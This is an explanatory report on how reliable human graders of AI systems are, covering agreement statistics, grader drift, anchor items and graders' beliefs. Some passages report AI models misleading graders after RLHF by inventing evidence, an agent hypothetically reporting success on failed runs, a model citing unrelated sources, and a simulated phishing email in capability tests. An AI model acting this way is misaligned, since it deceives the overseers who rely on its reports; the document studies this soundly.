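Caban's survey of 55 papers offers a better test than comparing unrelated projects, because the same four coders answered several questions about the same papers. Their alpha was 0.834 on which agreement statistic a paper had reported, which Caban attributes to the answer being printed in the paper. It was 0.525 on what kind of rating scale the paper had used, and only 0.371 on how many graders there were and whether they changed. Even a question that sounds factual, like this last one, can require interpretation when a paper describes its procedure vaguely. Three of the four coders were AI models, so human experts might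 show a different pattern.

Missing information also seems to cause disagreement. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the patient's question was ambiguous or left out something the physicians needed to know. They disagreed on only 13.4% of cases where the medical evidence was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree that evidence is unclear but fill in missing details about a patient differently. Better-written cases could reduce disagreement, though these categories explained only about 3% of its variation.

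### What if the work is all equally good?

A low coefficient may be due less to the question graders were asked than to similarity in the work they graded. Kappa and the intraclass correlation depend on telling items apart, so even excellent graders will get a low figure if the items hardly differ.

The lung cancer study shows how large this effect could be. If the experts' errors follow a bell curve and neither expert is harsher, an average gap of 0.67 points implies an error variance of about 0.35 for each score. Suppose the same two experts, with the same errors, had graded work whose true quality varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The intraclass correlation would have been:

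1.5² / (1.5² + 0.35) ≈ 0.87

If the true standard deviation had been only 0.25 points, it would have been about 0.15. Yao and colleagues point out that negative values can occur when the outputs vary little compared with the graders' disagreements. The average scores for the two kinds of agent were close, at 5.11 and 5.50.

However, this doesn't prove that the experts were good judges. Two people who ignored the work and gave scores clustered around five could also differ by 0.67 points on average. The scores vary so little that nobody can tell whether the experts were unable to see differences in the work or the work differed little.

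GDPval's results can also be read in two ways. Experts agreed most about the weaker models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's. That supports the idea that close comparisons cause disagreement. But chance agreement also rises when one side nearly always wins. If experts preferred the human's work 85% of the time, preferred the model's 10% of the time and called a tie 5% of the time, chance alone would give them a score of 78% on OpenAI's formula. Correcting each model's agreement figure for chance would show whether experts really judge weaker models more reliably.

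*AStockArena* (2026), a test of AI agents that make investment decisions, shows how much kappa depends on the mix of labels. Two sets of labels matched on 95.8% of items for one question and 94.4% for another, but kappa was 0.90 for the first and 0.48 for the second. On the second question, nearly every item was labelled "coherent", and all the disagreements were between that label and "partially coherent".

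HealthBench gives some direct support for the idea that borderline work causes disagreement. Physicians disagreed on only 1.9% of cases where the answers to a question nearly always met the criteria, but on 38.5% of cases where fewer than half did. The method may explain part of this gap, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality and disagreement from the same decisions, and cases with a pass rate near 50% have more room for disagreement. When they estimated each case's quality from the other cases instead, the effect remained but explained only 3% of the variation.

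An evaluator could separate these explanations by asking the same experts to judge a set of work, including some that is clearly poor and some that is clearly excellent, first overall and then on specific points. If the experts still disagreed about overall quality across that range, the question would be at fault. If agreement rose sharply, the original work had probably been too uniform to test the graders fairly.

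Evaluators can also easily inflate the agreement figure by adding obvious cases. Experts who agree perfectly about terrible work may still be guessing when they compare two leading models. Evaluators should therefore report agreement on close comparisons separately, since those decide which model ranks higher.

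## How is the work checked, and how is drift caught?

An agreement study usually covers a short period of grading. To compare this year's models with last year's, an evaluator needs graders who stay accurate and apply the same standard for months. Routine checks can catch a contractor who has become careless, but a change in the standard is harder to detect because all the contractors may change together.

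### Hidden items, double grading and written reasons

The first check uses a gold set like ARC's hundred or so expert ratings, with its items hidden in the contractors' ordinary work. *The Quest for Consistency*, an article from the exam-scoring company Measurement Incorporated, explains that such items measure graders' accuracy, while double grading measures only their consistency.

Each contractor sees few hidden items, however. If one gets 85% of 20 items right, the 95% margin of error is:

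1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 20) ≈ 0.16

If a contractor gets 17 of 20 checked items right, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 69% to 100%. With the same score on 100 items, the margin of error falls to about seven points either way. If a manager removes anyone who scores below 80% on 20 items, a contractor whose true accuracy is 85% has a 17% chance of losing the job, and one whose true accuracy is only 70% has a 24% chance of keeping it.

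Collecting more data is slow. A contractor who grades four trajectories an hour for 20 hours a week, with one hidden item in every 20, needs 25 weeks to reach 100 hidden items. By then they have seen every item in a 100-item gold set. Hidden items can be used to quickly catch someone who has stopped reading the trajectories, but they are a poor way to rank careful graders.

The next check is to have two contractors independently grade a share of the work. The Alignment Research Center advertised a job that included building a system to check whether contractors agreed on labels. The right share depends on the volume of work. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren, has sent 5% of responses to a second scorer for large state samples and 25% for smaller national ones. Both shares can yield the same number of double-scored responses.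 For example, 5% of 4,000 and 25% of 800 are both 200. NAEP's system picks the responses at random. If managers picked them, they might choose the hard cases, which would make agreement look worse than it was.

A manager should also read some of the written reasons. A contractor might mark the run with the blank file as a failure because the agent's summary was too short, without opening the file. That rating would count as correct on a hidden item, but the reason shows that the contractor will miss the next invented summary if it is longer.

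The last step is to act on the results. Measurement Incorporated describes deleting the scores of graders who do badly on the expert-scored items and having the work graded again. An evaluator who removes a contractor should also delete that contractor's ratings and have the work regraded, at least for everything since the last check the contractor passed, because otherwise the bad ratings stay in the dataset.

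Feedback can fix a specific mistake, such as not opening files, but it may not change how harshly somebody grades. *“On the same page”?*, a study of family doctors who examine medical students, found no evidence that giving examiners feedback on their marking reduced the differences in severity between them. The examiners were bad at estimating their own severity, and got worse at it after the feedback.

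### A second grade or a review?

In many projects, a second person reviews the first person's grade and corrects it if necessary. This catches errors but doesn't measure agreement, because the reviewer sees the first grade before making a judgement.

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three AI research agents on 70 management consulting tasks. One former consultant graded each of the 210 results on five criteria, from 0 to 3. A second expert could then confirm the grades, edit them with a one-line reason, or send them back. The reviewers recalculated important answers and checked whether sources existed and supported the claims. Checking sources is valuable because a grader who doesn't open the links could easily accept a citation that has nothing to do with the claim. On a task about delivery riders in India, for example,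 Claude Opus 4.6 cited real web pages on unrelated subjects, including a Chinese electronics datasheet.

But the procedure produces no kappa, as Asthana and colleagues point out, and they are preparing a study with independent double grading. The missing kappa matters in their benchmark because a 0 on any one criterion reduces the combined score for the whole piece of work to zero. Claude averaged 38.5 out of 100 with this rule and 50.2 without it. Scores therefore depend heavily on whether an expert gives a 0 or a 1, and the published data can't show how often two experts would agree.

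The rate at which reviewers confirm existing grades doesn't measure how often independent graders would agree. If two people grading independently would agree on 75% of items, a reviewer who sees the first person's grades might still change only 5% of them, because most of the grades they would have given differently look defensible. Reporting this as 95% agreement would be badly misleading. An evaluator can both measure agreement and catch errors by having the second person enter a grade before seeing the first, then comparing the two.

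### How one grader's standard moves

Drift can happen within a single day. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) reports on a clinical exam at a British medical school. Examiners scored videos of students in between live candidates, with some examiners seeing a given video early in the session and others seeing it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 when seen early and 18.6 when seen late. Because the videos were identical, the examiners' scoring must have changed. The full set of scores, which included the live candidates, showed no such trend, so an exam board that looked only at its ordinary data would have missed the drift.

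The direction of drift is hard to predict. Yeates and colleagues describe an earlier exam in which scores rose by 8.8% from the first station to the last, and another in which they fell by 3.27% between the first and last groups. The researchers who found the rise attributed it to fatigue, but neither they nor Yeates and colleagues tested that explanation. An evaluator therefore can't assume that tired graders are harsh and raise the scores they gave in the afternoon.

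A grader's judgements can also change from one day to the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, one annotator called 5.6% of items from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so it jumped between batches rather than rising gradually.

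An examiner's severity is only partly stable over several years. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency* compared the severity of 749 examiners in a British exam for physicians across two periods, 2000 to 2001 and 2001 to 2004. The correlation between the two periods was 0.455. It was still only 0.598 for the 157 examiners who had seen the most candidates, whose severity the researchers could measure best. How harshly a contractor graded last year may therefore be a poor basis for correcting this year's grades.

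These changes can have little overall effect in a large, closely managed programme. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that mathematics scoring was fairly stable, short English answers were scored slightly more harshly over time, and essay scores drifted in both directions. The combined effect was less than one point on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. The company was assessing its own kind of work, but the result is plausible because students answer many questions and different graders' changes partly cancel out. An AI evaluation with four graders and one overall rating is much less protected against drift.

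### Criteria that change as graders see more work

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues named a different problem "criteria drift". They watched people write criteria for a language model's output and then grade examples. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade some outputs to work out what their criteria were. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants required extracted names to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with a single exception, but they changed how they interpreted the rule as they saw more outputs.

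*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes among experts and lay people, who became more likely to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing some outputs. The study raises the question of whether they are discovering what they care about or just reacting to the examples in front of them. If a model formats its answers badly, graders may add a formatting rule that they would not otherwise have thought they needed.

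Some of this drift is an improvement, because a rubric written before anyone has seen any trajectories probably has gaps. The damage comes from mixing ratings made under the old and new interpretations. An evaluator can limit it by having graders work through a pilot batch, fixing the rubric, and then regrading the batch. If a serious gap appears later, the evaluator should record when the rubric changed and regrade the earlier work that the change affects.

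### Standards that rise as models improve

The best evidence that a whole population can drift comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for either one, a tie, or both being bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed.

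If *q*ₐ and *q*_b are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and *r* is the lowest quality the voter will accept, the voter calls both bad when:

max(*q*ₐ, *q*_b) < *r*

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, and the share rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters had become harder to satisfy, but in 2024 those who did pick a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the year as at the start.

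The growing number of new voters doesn't explain the rise. Individual voters' rates rose by 1.90 points a month among those seen over at least a month, and people who joined later were already harsher in their first recorded vote. It is harder to rule out that the questions became more difficult, because the data did not include their text. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the questions' language, subject and difficulty, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. On easy English questions, it was 1.30.

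They could not tell whether voters had raised *r* or had become better at spotting flaws, which lowers *q*. Either change would spoil a comparison between scores from different years. The voters were members of the public with no rubric, and the data stop in 2024. Contractors with written criteria may drift less, but they too use each new generation of models, and they can read a rubric word like "adequate" more strictly as their expectations rise.

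### Why agreement stays high

A check on agreement would not detect a shift that graders share. If two graders both start scoring every item 0.4 points lower, the gap between their scores on each item and the intraclass correlation stay the same, as long as no score reaches the bottom of the scale.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) shows how much ordinary double grading can fix and what its limits are. It evaluates an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings against a rubric between March and August. One reviewer worked on every batch, and a second, who joined in May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first.

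The raw scores were almost flat, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for who had done the scoring, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.102 a month. Between 9 May and 10 August, the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the stricter reviewer's scores lowered the average by 0.34, which hid most of the improvement. The adjustment was possible only because both reviewers had worked on the same batches. If the second had simply replaced the first, nobody could have separated the new reviewer's severity from a change in the agent.

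As a check, the researchers looked only at the first reviewer's scores, which rose by 0.124 a month. They also found that the gap between the two reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they shared, with no trend. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that neither check could rule out that both reviewers' standards had moved together, so they had to assume that this hadn't happened.

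NAEP checks for drift by having current scorers rescore some responses from an earlier year. According to NCES, the US government's education statistics centre, agreement between the old and new scores on two- and three-point questions should be within 8 percent of the agreement among scorers in the earlier year. Kappa should also be above 0.7. If scorers agree with each other but not with their predecessors, the scoring standard has probably changed.

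### Correcting a score with anchor items

An AI evaluation can do the same with anchor items, which are pieces of work that graders rate again at intervals. Suppose an old model scores 3.4 out of 5 at a time when the anchors average 3.5. Several months later, a new model also scores 3.4, but the same anchors now average only 3.1:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.4 | 3.4 |
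| Anchor average at the time | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Score relative to the anchors | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Both models have a raw score of 3.4, but the score for the unchanged anchors fell from 3.5 to 3.1, so the graders must have become 0.4 points harsher. On the original standard, the new model scores 3.4 + 0.4 = 3.8, which is 0.4 better than the old one.

The precision of that correction depends on how many anchors there are and how much the change in rating varies between them. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.8, then 20 anchors give a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.8/√20, or about 0.35. The true improvement could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.75, and uncertainty in the models' own scores would widen that range. With 80 anchors, the margin would be about 0.18.

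Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used this kind of correction with very few anchors. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate AI-generated research ideas out of ten, then tuned the AI system to those ratings and had the same people rate a second set. Each person also rated one human-written idea both times, without knowing it would be repeated. The AI's ideas scored 0.29 points higher the second time, but the repeated human-written ideas scored 0.44 points higher, so the AI's improvement disappeared after the correction.

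The title overstates the evidence. The confidence interval for the 0.44 rise ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the researchers' standard may not have changed. The study shows more clearly that individuals were inconsistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 between their two ratings of the same idea. Subtracting a noisy anchor adds its noise to the result, and the corrected data were compatible with anything from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45.

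Anchors work much better in large numbers. Chen and colleagues found that, for 18 unchanged models in Chatbot Arena, the rate of "both are bad" votes in the models' contests rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, they then estimated each month's shift from contests that did not involve it and subtracted that shift, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

The anchors also have to cover every criterion that needs correcting. In Zhang and Esposito's study, the stricter reviewer scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than the other reviewer on delays in the conversation but only 0.13 lower on its structure, and flagged fewer critical failures. A single correction for overall harshness would have made some of those scores less accurate.

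### Anchors that mislead

Choosing anchors by their old scores can make graders appear to have become more lenient when their standard hasn't changed. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an example with 100 exam answers, half originally scored 1 and half scored 2. On rescoring, 90 of them got a 2, so the average rose from 1.5 to 1.9. This could happen without any drift if 90% of all the original answers had scored 2 and scores for the same answer varied purely by chance. Graders applying the old standard would then give a 2 to 90% of the answers they rescored, whatever those answers had originally scored.

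Real ratings are much better than chance, so the false drift would be smaller, but it can go in either direction and can hide a real change. Donoghue and Sgammato tested a remedy that handles each original score separately. For answers that first scored 1, for example, it compares the new scores with those a second grader gave such answers in the original round. An evaluator can do this only if some of the original work was graded twice. Picking anchors at random from all the original work would also remove the bias in this example.

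Another danger is that graders recognise the anchors and repeat their old ratings. If they do this for every anchor in the worked example, the anchors will still average 3.5, the correction will be zero, and the new model's improvement will not show. If they do it for half of them, the anchors will average 3.3 and the improvement will look like 0.2.

Graders may also realise that an item is a check and treat it more carefully. In *Measuring the reliability of observational data* (1973), observers recorded disruptive behaviour while two assessors, each with their own version of the coding rules, checked their work. When the observers knew which assessor was checking them, they agreed more with that assessor than with the other. When they didn't know anyone was checking them, they agreed substantially less with both.

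Anchors from old models are easy to recognise, because a clumsy trajectory from 2023 stands out among work from 2026. An evaluator can hide them among other old work, spread them out, and keep several sets so that no contractor sees the same set too often. Each new set should be used alongside the last for at least one round, so that grades on the two can be compared.

### Mixed batches, charts and statistical models

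A simpler defence is to save the old model's work and have people grade it again alongside the new model's, in one randomly ordered batch. Any change in the graders' standard since the first round then affects both models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* makes a similar point about the annotator in its study whose rate jumped. Because the items were in random order, the jump affected all the groups of papers alike, so comparisons between groups were safer than the absolute rates.

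When the two sets are mixed, seeing excellent work from a new model might make graders harsher on the next piece of old work, which would exaggerate the difference between the old and new work. Earlier experiments with medical examiners found a moderate effect of this kind, but Yeates and colleagues found none in their exam, and Chen and colleagues found that voters were not harsher just after seeing a strong model. The effect seems to depend on the setting, and random order at least lets an evaluator test for it.

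A manager can find out whose standards have shifted by charting the average gap each month between each contractor's ratings of the anchors and the original ratings. With 25 anchors a month and a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.16. Warning lines at three standard errors would catch a sudden change of about half a point. Lines at two standard errors would catch smaller changes, but among 30 contractors whose standards hadn't shifted, one or two would cross them every month by chance.

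Statistical models can use all the ratings, not only the anchors. They treat a rating as the quality of the work minus the grader's severity, and the newer ones let severity vary. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* links each grader's severity in one period to their severity in the period before, which allows for gradual change without treating every odd rating as drift. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) is designed for graders whose behaviour changes with the order of the items.

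A model that treats each score as the item's quality minus the grader's severity cannot detect drift shared by all graders unless they grade some work of known constant quality in both periods. If every new item is 0.4 points better and every grader is 0.4 points harsher, the scores are the same as if nothing had changed.

### Recalibration meetings

When ratings start to diverge, managers often call the graders together to discuss difficult cases. NAEP makes its trainers responsible for preventing drift in their teams, with practice responses and wall charts to remind scorers of the standard. Group discussions can bring graders back into agreement with each other, but their shared standard may shift.

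Suppose experts originally gave a trajectory a 4, and five contractors now give it 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. If the contractors meet and settle on 3, they will agree perfectly, but the only one who still matched the experts will have moved away from the original standard. A confident trainer could have the same effect on a whole team. The observers in the 1973 experiment adjusted their criteria to match whichever assessor they knew was checking them, though they were responding to supervision rather than group discussion.

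A meeting may also produce a small rule that has a large effect on scores. *Who Drifted* (2026) gave an AI grader stricter instructions to imitate a grader whose standard had changed. One instruction was to always choose the lower score when undecided between two adjacent ones. Five contractors could easily agree on the same rule to save time, and every borderline case would then get the lower score.

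The manager should therefore start the meeting from the experts' original ratings and reasons, and write down any new rule with its date. Contractors should grade a fresh set of anchors just before the meeting and another just after. If they agree more with each other afterwards but their average moves away from the experts' original ratings, the meeting has changed the standard, and scores from before and after it need a correction before they can be compared.

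## How do graders' own beliefs enter their ratings, and what keeps them out?

Regrading old work can detect a shift in standards, but not a mistaken belief that graders have held from the start. Such a belief does the most damage when a contractor simulates the environment, as ARC's contractors did in 2022. Suppose a model emails an office worker, posing as the IT department, and asks for a password. The contractor has to write the worker's reply. A contractor who thinks language models write clumsy scams will probably make the worker refuse, while one who finds them persuasive may have the worker hand over the password. The log then records the model as having failed or succeeded, even though the contractor's opinion of models determined the outcome.

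The effect grows when a plan has several such steps. If a plan needs three strangers to cooperate and the contractor gives each a 50% chance of cooperating, the plan succeeds 12.5% of the time (0.5³). If another contractor gives each an 80% chance, it succeeds 51% of the time (0.8³).

Wargames have the same problem when referees use their own expertise to decide what the players' actions lead to. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* explains that this "free adjudication" can handle situations that fixed rules don't cover, but leaves a lot of room for the referees' opinions and biases. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) advises against using the sponsor or key stakeholders as referees. ARC's 2023 tests would have gone against this advice, because its own researchers answered the agents' emails.

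Even experts can be wrong about what AI does in their own jobs. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an experiment in which developers took 20% longer to finish tasks with AI, but still believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Accurate beliefs also go out of date. METR (2026), which ran the experiment, thinks AI was probably doing more to speed developers up by early 2026. But it considers its newer data unreliable, partly because more developers declined to take part if they might have to work without AI.

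### Arguing about barriers, and who does the arguing

Barnes partly checked these beliefs at ARC by having the team argue against its own claims that a step was too hard for current models. In the email example, one contractor might say that the model will never get a password because office workers know not to share them. Another might answer that the agent could buy a leaked password or find a prompt that produces a much better email.

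A demonstration is a stronger check than an argument. Anyone can read the better email, but somebody still has to judge whether it would fool the worker. If both contractors overestimate how gullible office workers are, neither will object. The exercise also tests only claims that a model can't do something. To test the belief that it can, the team would have to argue that its simulated successes would have failed in reality.

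ARC advertised for contractors on the Alignment Forum, where many readers worry about AI risk. That worry could bias a contractor towards seeing dangerous abilities, or towards being especially strict because a false alarm would damage the project's credibility. There is no direct evidence on whether any of ARC's contractors was biased in either way. Helm-Burger's interest in the wider implications got in the way of the work, but that doesn't show it changed any ratings.

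An evaluator could cheaply test whether contractors' beliefs about models affect their grades. Before starting work, the contractors would estimate how likely current models are to complete a set of tasks. They would then all grade the same recorded attempts, and the evaluator could check whether those who gave higher estimates passed more of them.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more detailed picture of how experts' beliefs affect their ratings of AI. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented messages about mental health problems. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 answers each. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the person described it.

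The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and practising together, then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each answer. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors: severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement, and boundaries. "Boundaries" meant how clearly the model explained its limits and advised people to see a professional when they needed one.

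Agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and Jafari and colleagues count anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the figure for active listening only to 0.556. Krippendorff's alpha was negative for four factors and lowest for boundaries, at −0.203.

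In Jafari and colleagues' study, the psychiatrists' scores differed from the average for the same answer by 0.602 points for answers to people with hallucinations, 0.598 on suicide, 0.566 on self-harm and 0.461 on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The paper emphasises suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, as the topics with the most disagreement, but the figure for hallucinations was slightly higher. The gap between suicide and ADHD was also modest, with a confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256.

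In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different approaches. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly generous if it couldn't. Expert B wanted answers that would lead people to seek help, so a safe but cold answer could still fail. Expert C stressed cultural context and wanted the model to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4.

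Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different but coherent clinical philosophies and disagree about principles, so better measurement would not remove the disagreement. They add that the scores partly reflected the psychiatrists' existing views on whether and how people should use AI for mental health support.

### Principled disagreement or a faulty rubric?

The rubric explains at least part of the largest disagreement, which was over boundaries. Its description of a 2 begins "No disclaimer", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation to seek professional care when necessary. An answer that recommended a doctor but didn't say it came from an AI fits neither description. Expert C looked for the statement and, not finding it, gave a 2. Expert A thought it was enough for the model to suggest professional help and not claim to be giving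 therapy.

The psychiatrists would probably have agreed much more if they had been asked to mark, yes or no, whether the model said it was an AI and whether it recommended professional help. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but readers would have known what the dispute was about.

The average scores for harm raise another problem:

| Factor | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
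|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |

In the rubric that Jafari and colleagues published, a 5 for severity means "No foreseeable harm", so Expert C's high harm scores indicate that C thought the answers were safer than the other two experts did. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret the scores as meaning that C thought the answers were more dangerous, which would fit C's strictness about boundaries and empathy. If C had used the scale backwards, an average of 4.73 would mean that C expected most of the answers to risk death or irreversible harm, which is hard to believe. The harm scores therefore don't support the idea that one strict philosophy lay behind all of C's ratings.

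The negative alpha is also less dramatic than it looks, because a steady difference in severity between graders can make alpha negative by itself. Suppose one grader always gives a 4, another a 3 and another a 2. Two ratings of the same answer always come from different people, but about a third of all pairs of ratings come from the same person and match exactly. The expected difference *D*ₑ is therefore about two-thirds of the observed difference *D*ₒ, and alpha, which is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, is about −0.5. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But the intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly positive, so on average their scores tended to rise and fall together. An alpha of −0.203 is what one would expect if Expert C was simply much stricter than the others.

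Each philosophy was represented by only one of the three psychiatrists, so the study can't separate a "safety-first" approach from one psychiatrist's habits. Nobody rated an answer twice, so we can't tell how often the psychiatrists would have changed their own ratings. They also explained their ratings afterwards, when they could easily have found good reasons for scores they had given on instinct. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge the small panel and the lack of repeat ratings. They describe the result as proof that such disagreement between psychiatrists can occur, and call for other panels to repeat the study.

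Better measurement seems to have helped a similar project, VERA-MH, which tests how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. In its first round, 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations, and any two of them gave the same rating only 43% of the time (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 2025). The researchers blamed limited training and unclear response options.

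For the next round in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) trained six clinicians and gave them a form with 30 specific items, each linked to a particular rating. Three clinicians independently rated each of 90 conversations. Alpha was 0.77, and the ratings matched in 83% of pairs, with 229 disagreements in 1,350.

This comparison is imperfect because the rubric, the training and the conversations all changed. The six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and may have shared its views. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the project, explains that the rubric covers only safety, not how well a chatbot treats a condition, so clinicians didn't have to settle some of the broader questions that the psychiatrists faced. Some disagreements were still large, with one clinician choosing "Best Practice" and the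 other "High Potential for Harm" in 27.5% of the mismatched pairs.

Still, the second round shows that clinicians can agree reasonably well about conversations involving suicide. Jafari and colleagues have good evidence that Experts A and C sincerely disagreed about disclaimers, but much weaker evidence that agreement would have stayed as low with a better rubric.

### When the work itself is persuasive

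Graders also have beliefs about what good work looks like, such as that someone who sounds confident probably knows the subject. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the answers that contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves:

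| Hidden instruction | Answers crowdworkers marked as wrong | Answers researchers marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, yet crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The researchers admit that their own labels weren't strictly unbiased. Low pay per item may also have contributed to this discrepancy. Crowdworkers earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, at a median rate of just over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes on each pair and had little time to look anything up.

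Crowdworkers also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. A bad overall impression could lower ratings on unrelated criteria too. When Hosking and colleagues showed people an answer to a different request, the raters marked it as less factual as well as irrelevant. A contractor might likewise mark an agent's report as less factual because it is badly formatted, or give a polished one too much credit.

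A model trained on human approval could learn to exploit these habits. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. Graders had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the graders' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs, and from 40.8% to 48.2% in one of two versions of the story task. The trained models invented supporting evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

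Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. In the story task, the software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The program that rewarded the model had no access to the story, so it could reward answers for sounding right but couldn't check them against the text. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one version of the task and used a newer model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%.

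They did not repeat the tests with human graders. The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence that graders with little time are easy to persuade, because its graders approved more wrong answers, whatever caused the models to write them.

Some newer tests change only the style of an answer, though they use automated graders. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a model to make wrong answers sound certain and to lay out faulty mathematics like a textbook, without changing the content. In one hard example from *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a sentence describing a confident, constructive tone raised an automated grader's confidence in the wrong program from 0.562 to 0.852. An evaluator could test contractors the same way by writing a hesitant and a confident summary of the same failed run and showing each to different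 people.

### Why agreement can hide a shared belief

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task, of which 40 succeed and 60 fail. In 20 of the failures, it confidently reports success. Two graders who trust the agent's reports both pass the same 60 attempts. Their kappa is a perfect 1, but they are wrong about 20 attempts. A third grader checks the files and grades all 100 correctly, but agrees with each of the others on only 80, for a kappa of 0.62.

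Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have shared a blind spot of this kind. They missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found, even though they passed more than 97% of the attention checks. Their agreement on factual errors, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.64, which the researchers considered good.

Adding graders who share a belief makes the result look more precise without making it more accurate. Suppose all graders score an agent's work 0.5 points too high because they trust its tone, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. The random error in the average is 0.4 points with four graders (0.8/√4) and 0.1 with 64, but the shared error of 0.5 points remains in both cases.

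### What keeps beliefs out?

Hiding who produced the work effectively keeps graders' beliefs about its source out of their ratings. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed 556 people passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one short story in 99 styles, alongside GPT-4's versions, and asked which better matched a given style. Participants picked GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without author labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The texts were the same, so the labels alone moved the result by up to 13.7 percentage points. Judging literary style depends more on taste than grading most capability tests does, and the effect may be smaller where graders can check the answer.

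Graders can often identify the source despite blinding, as in GDPval, where models' writing styles revealed them. An evaluator can measure this by asking graders to guess the source after they submit their ratings. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians didn't know which chatbot they were rating, but they rated 10 to 20 of its conversations at a time, so they could have formed an opinion of it. The psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each answer, but they probably knew that all the answers came from AI, so their views on AI in mental health could still have affected their scores. In a live session, an evaluator could mix the model's options with actions written by another person and remove the labels.

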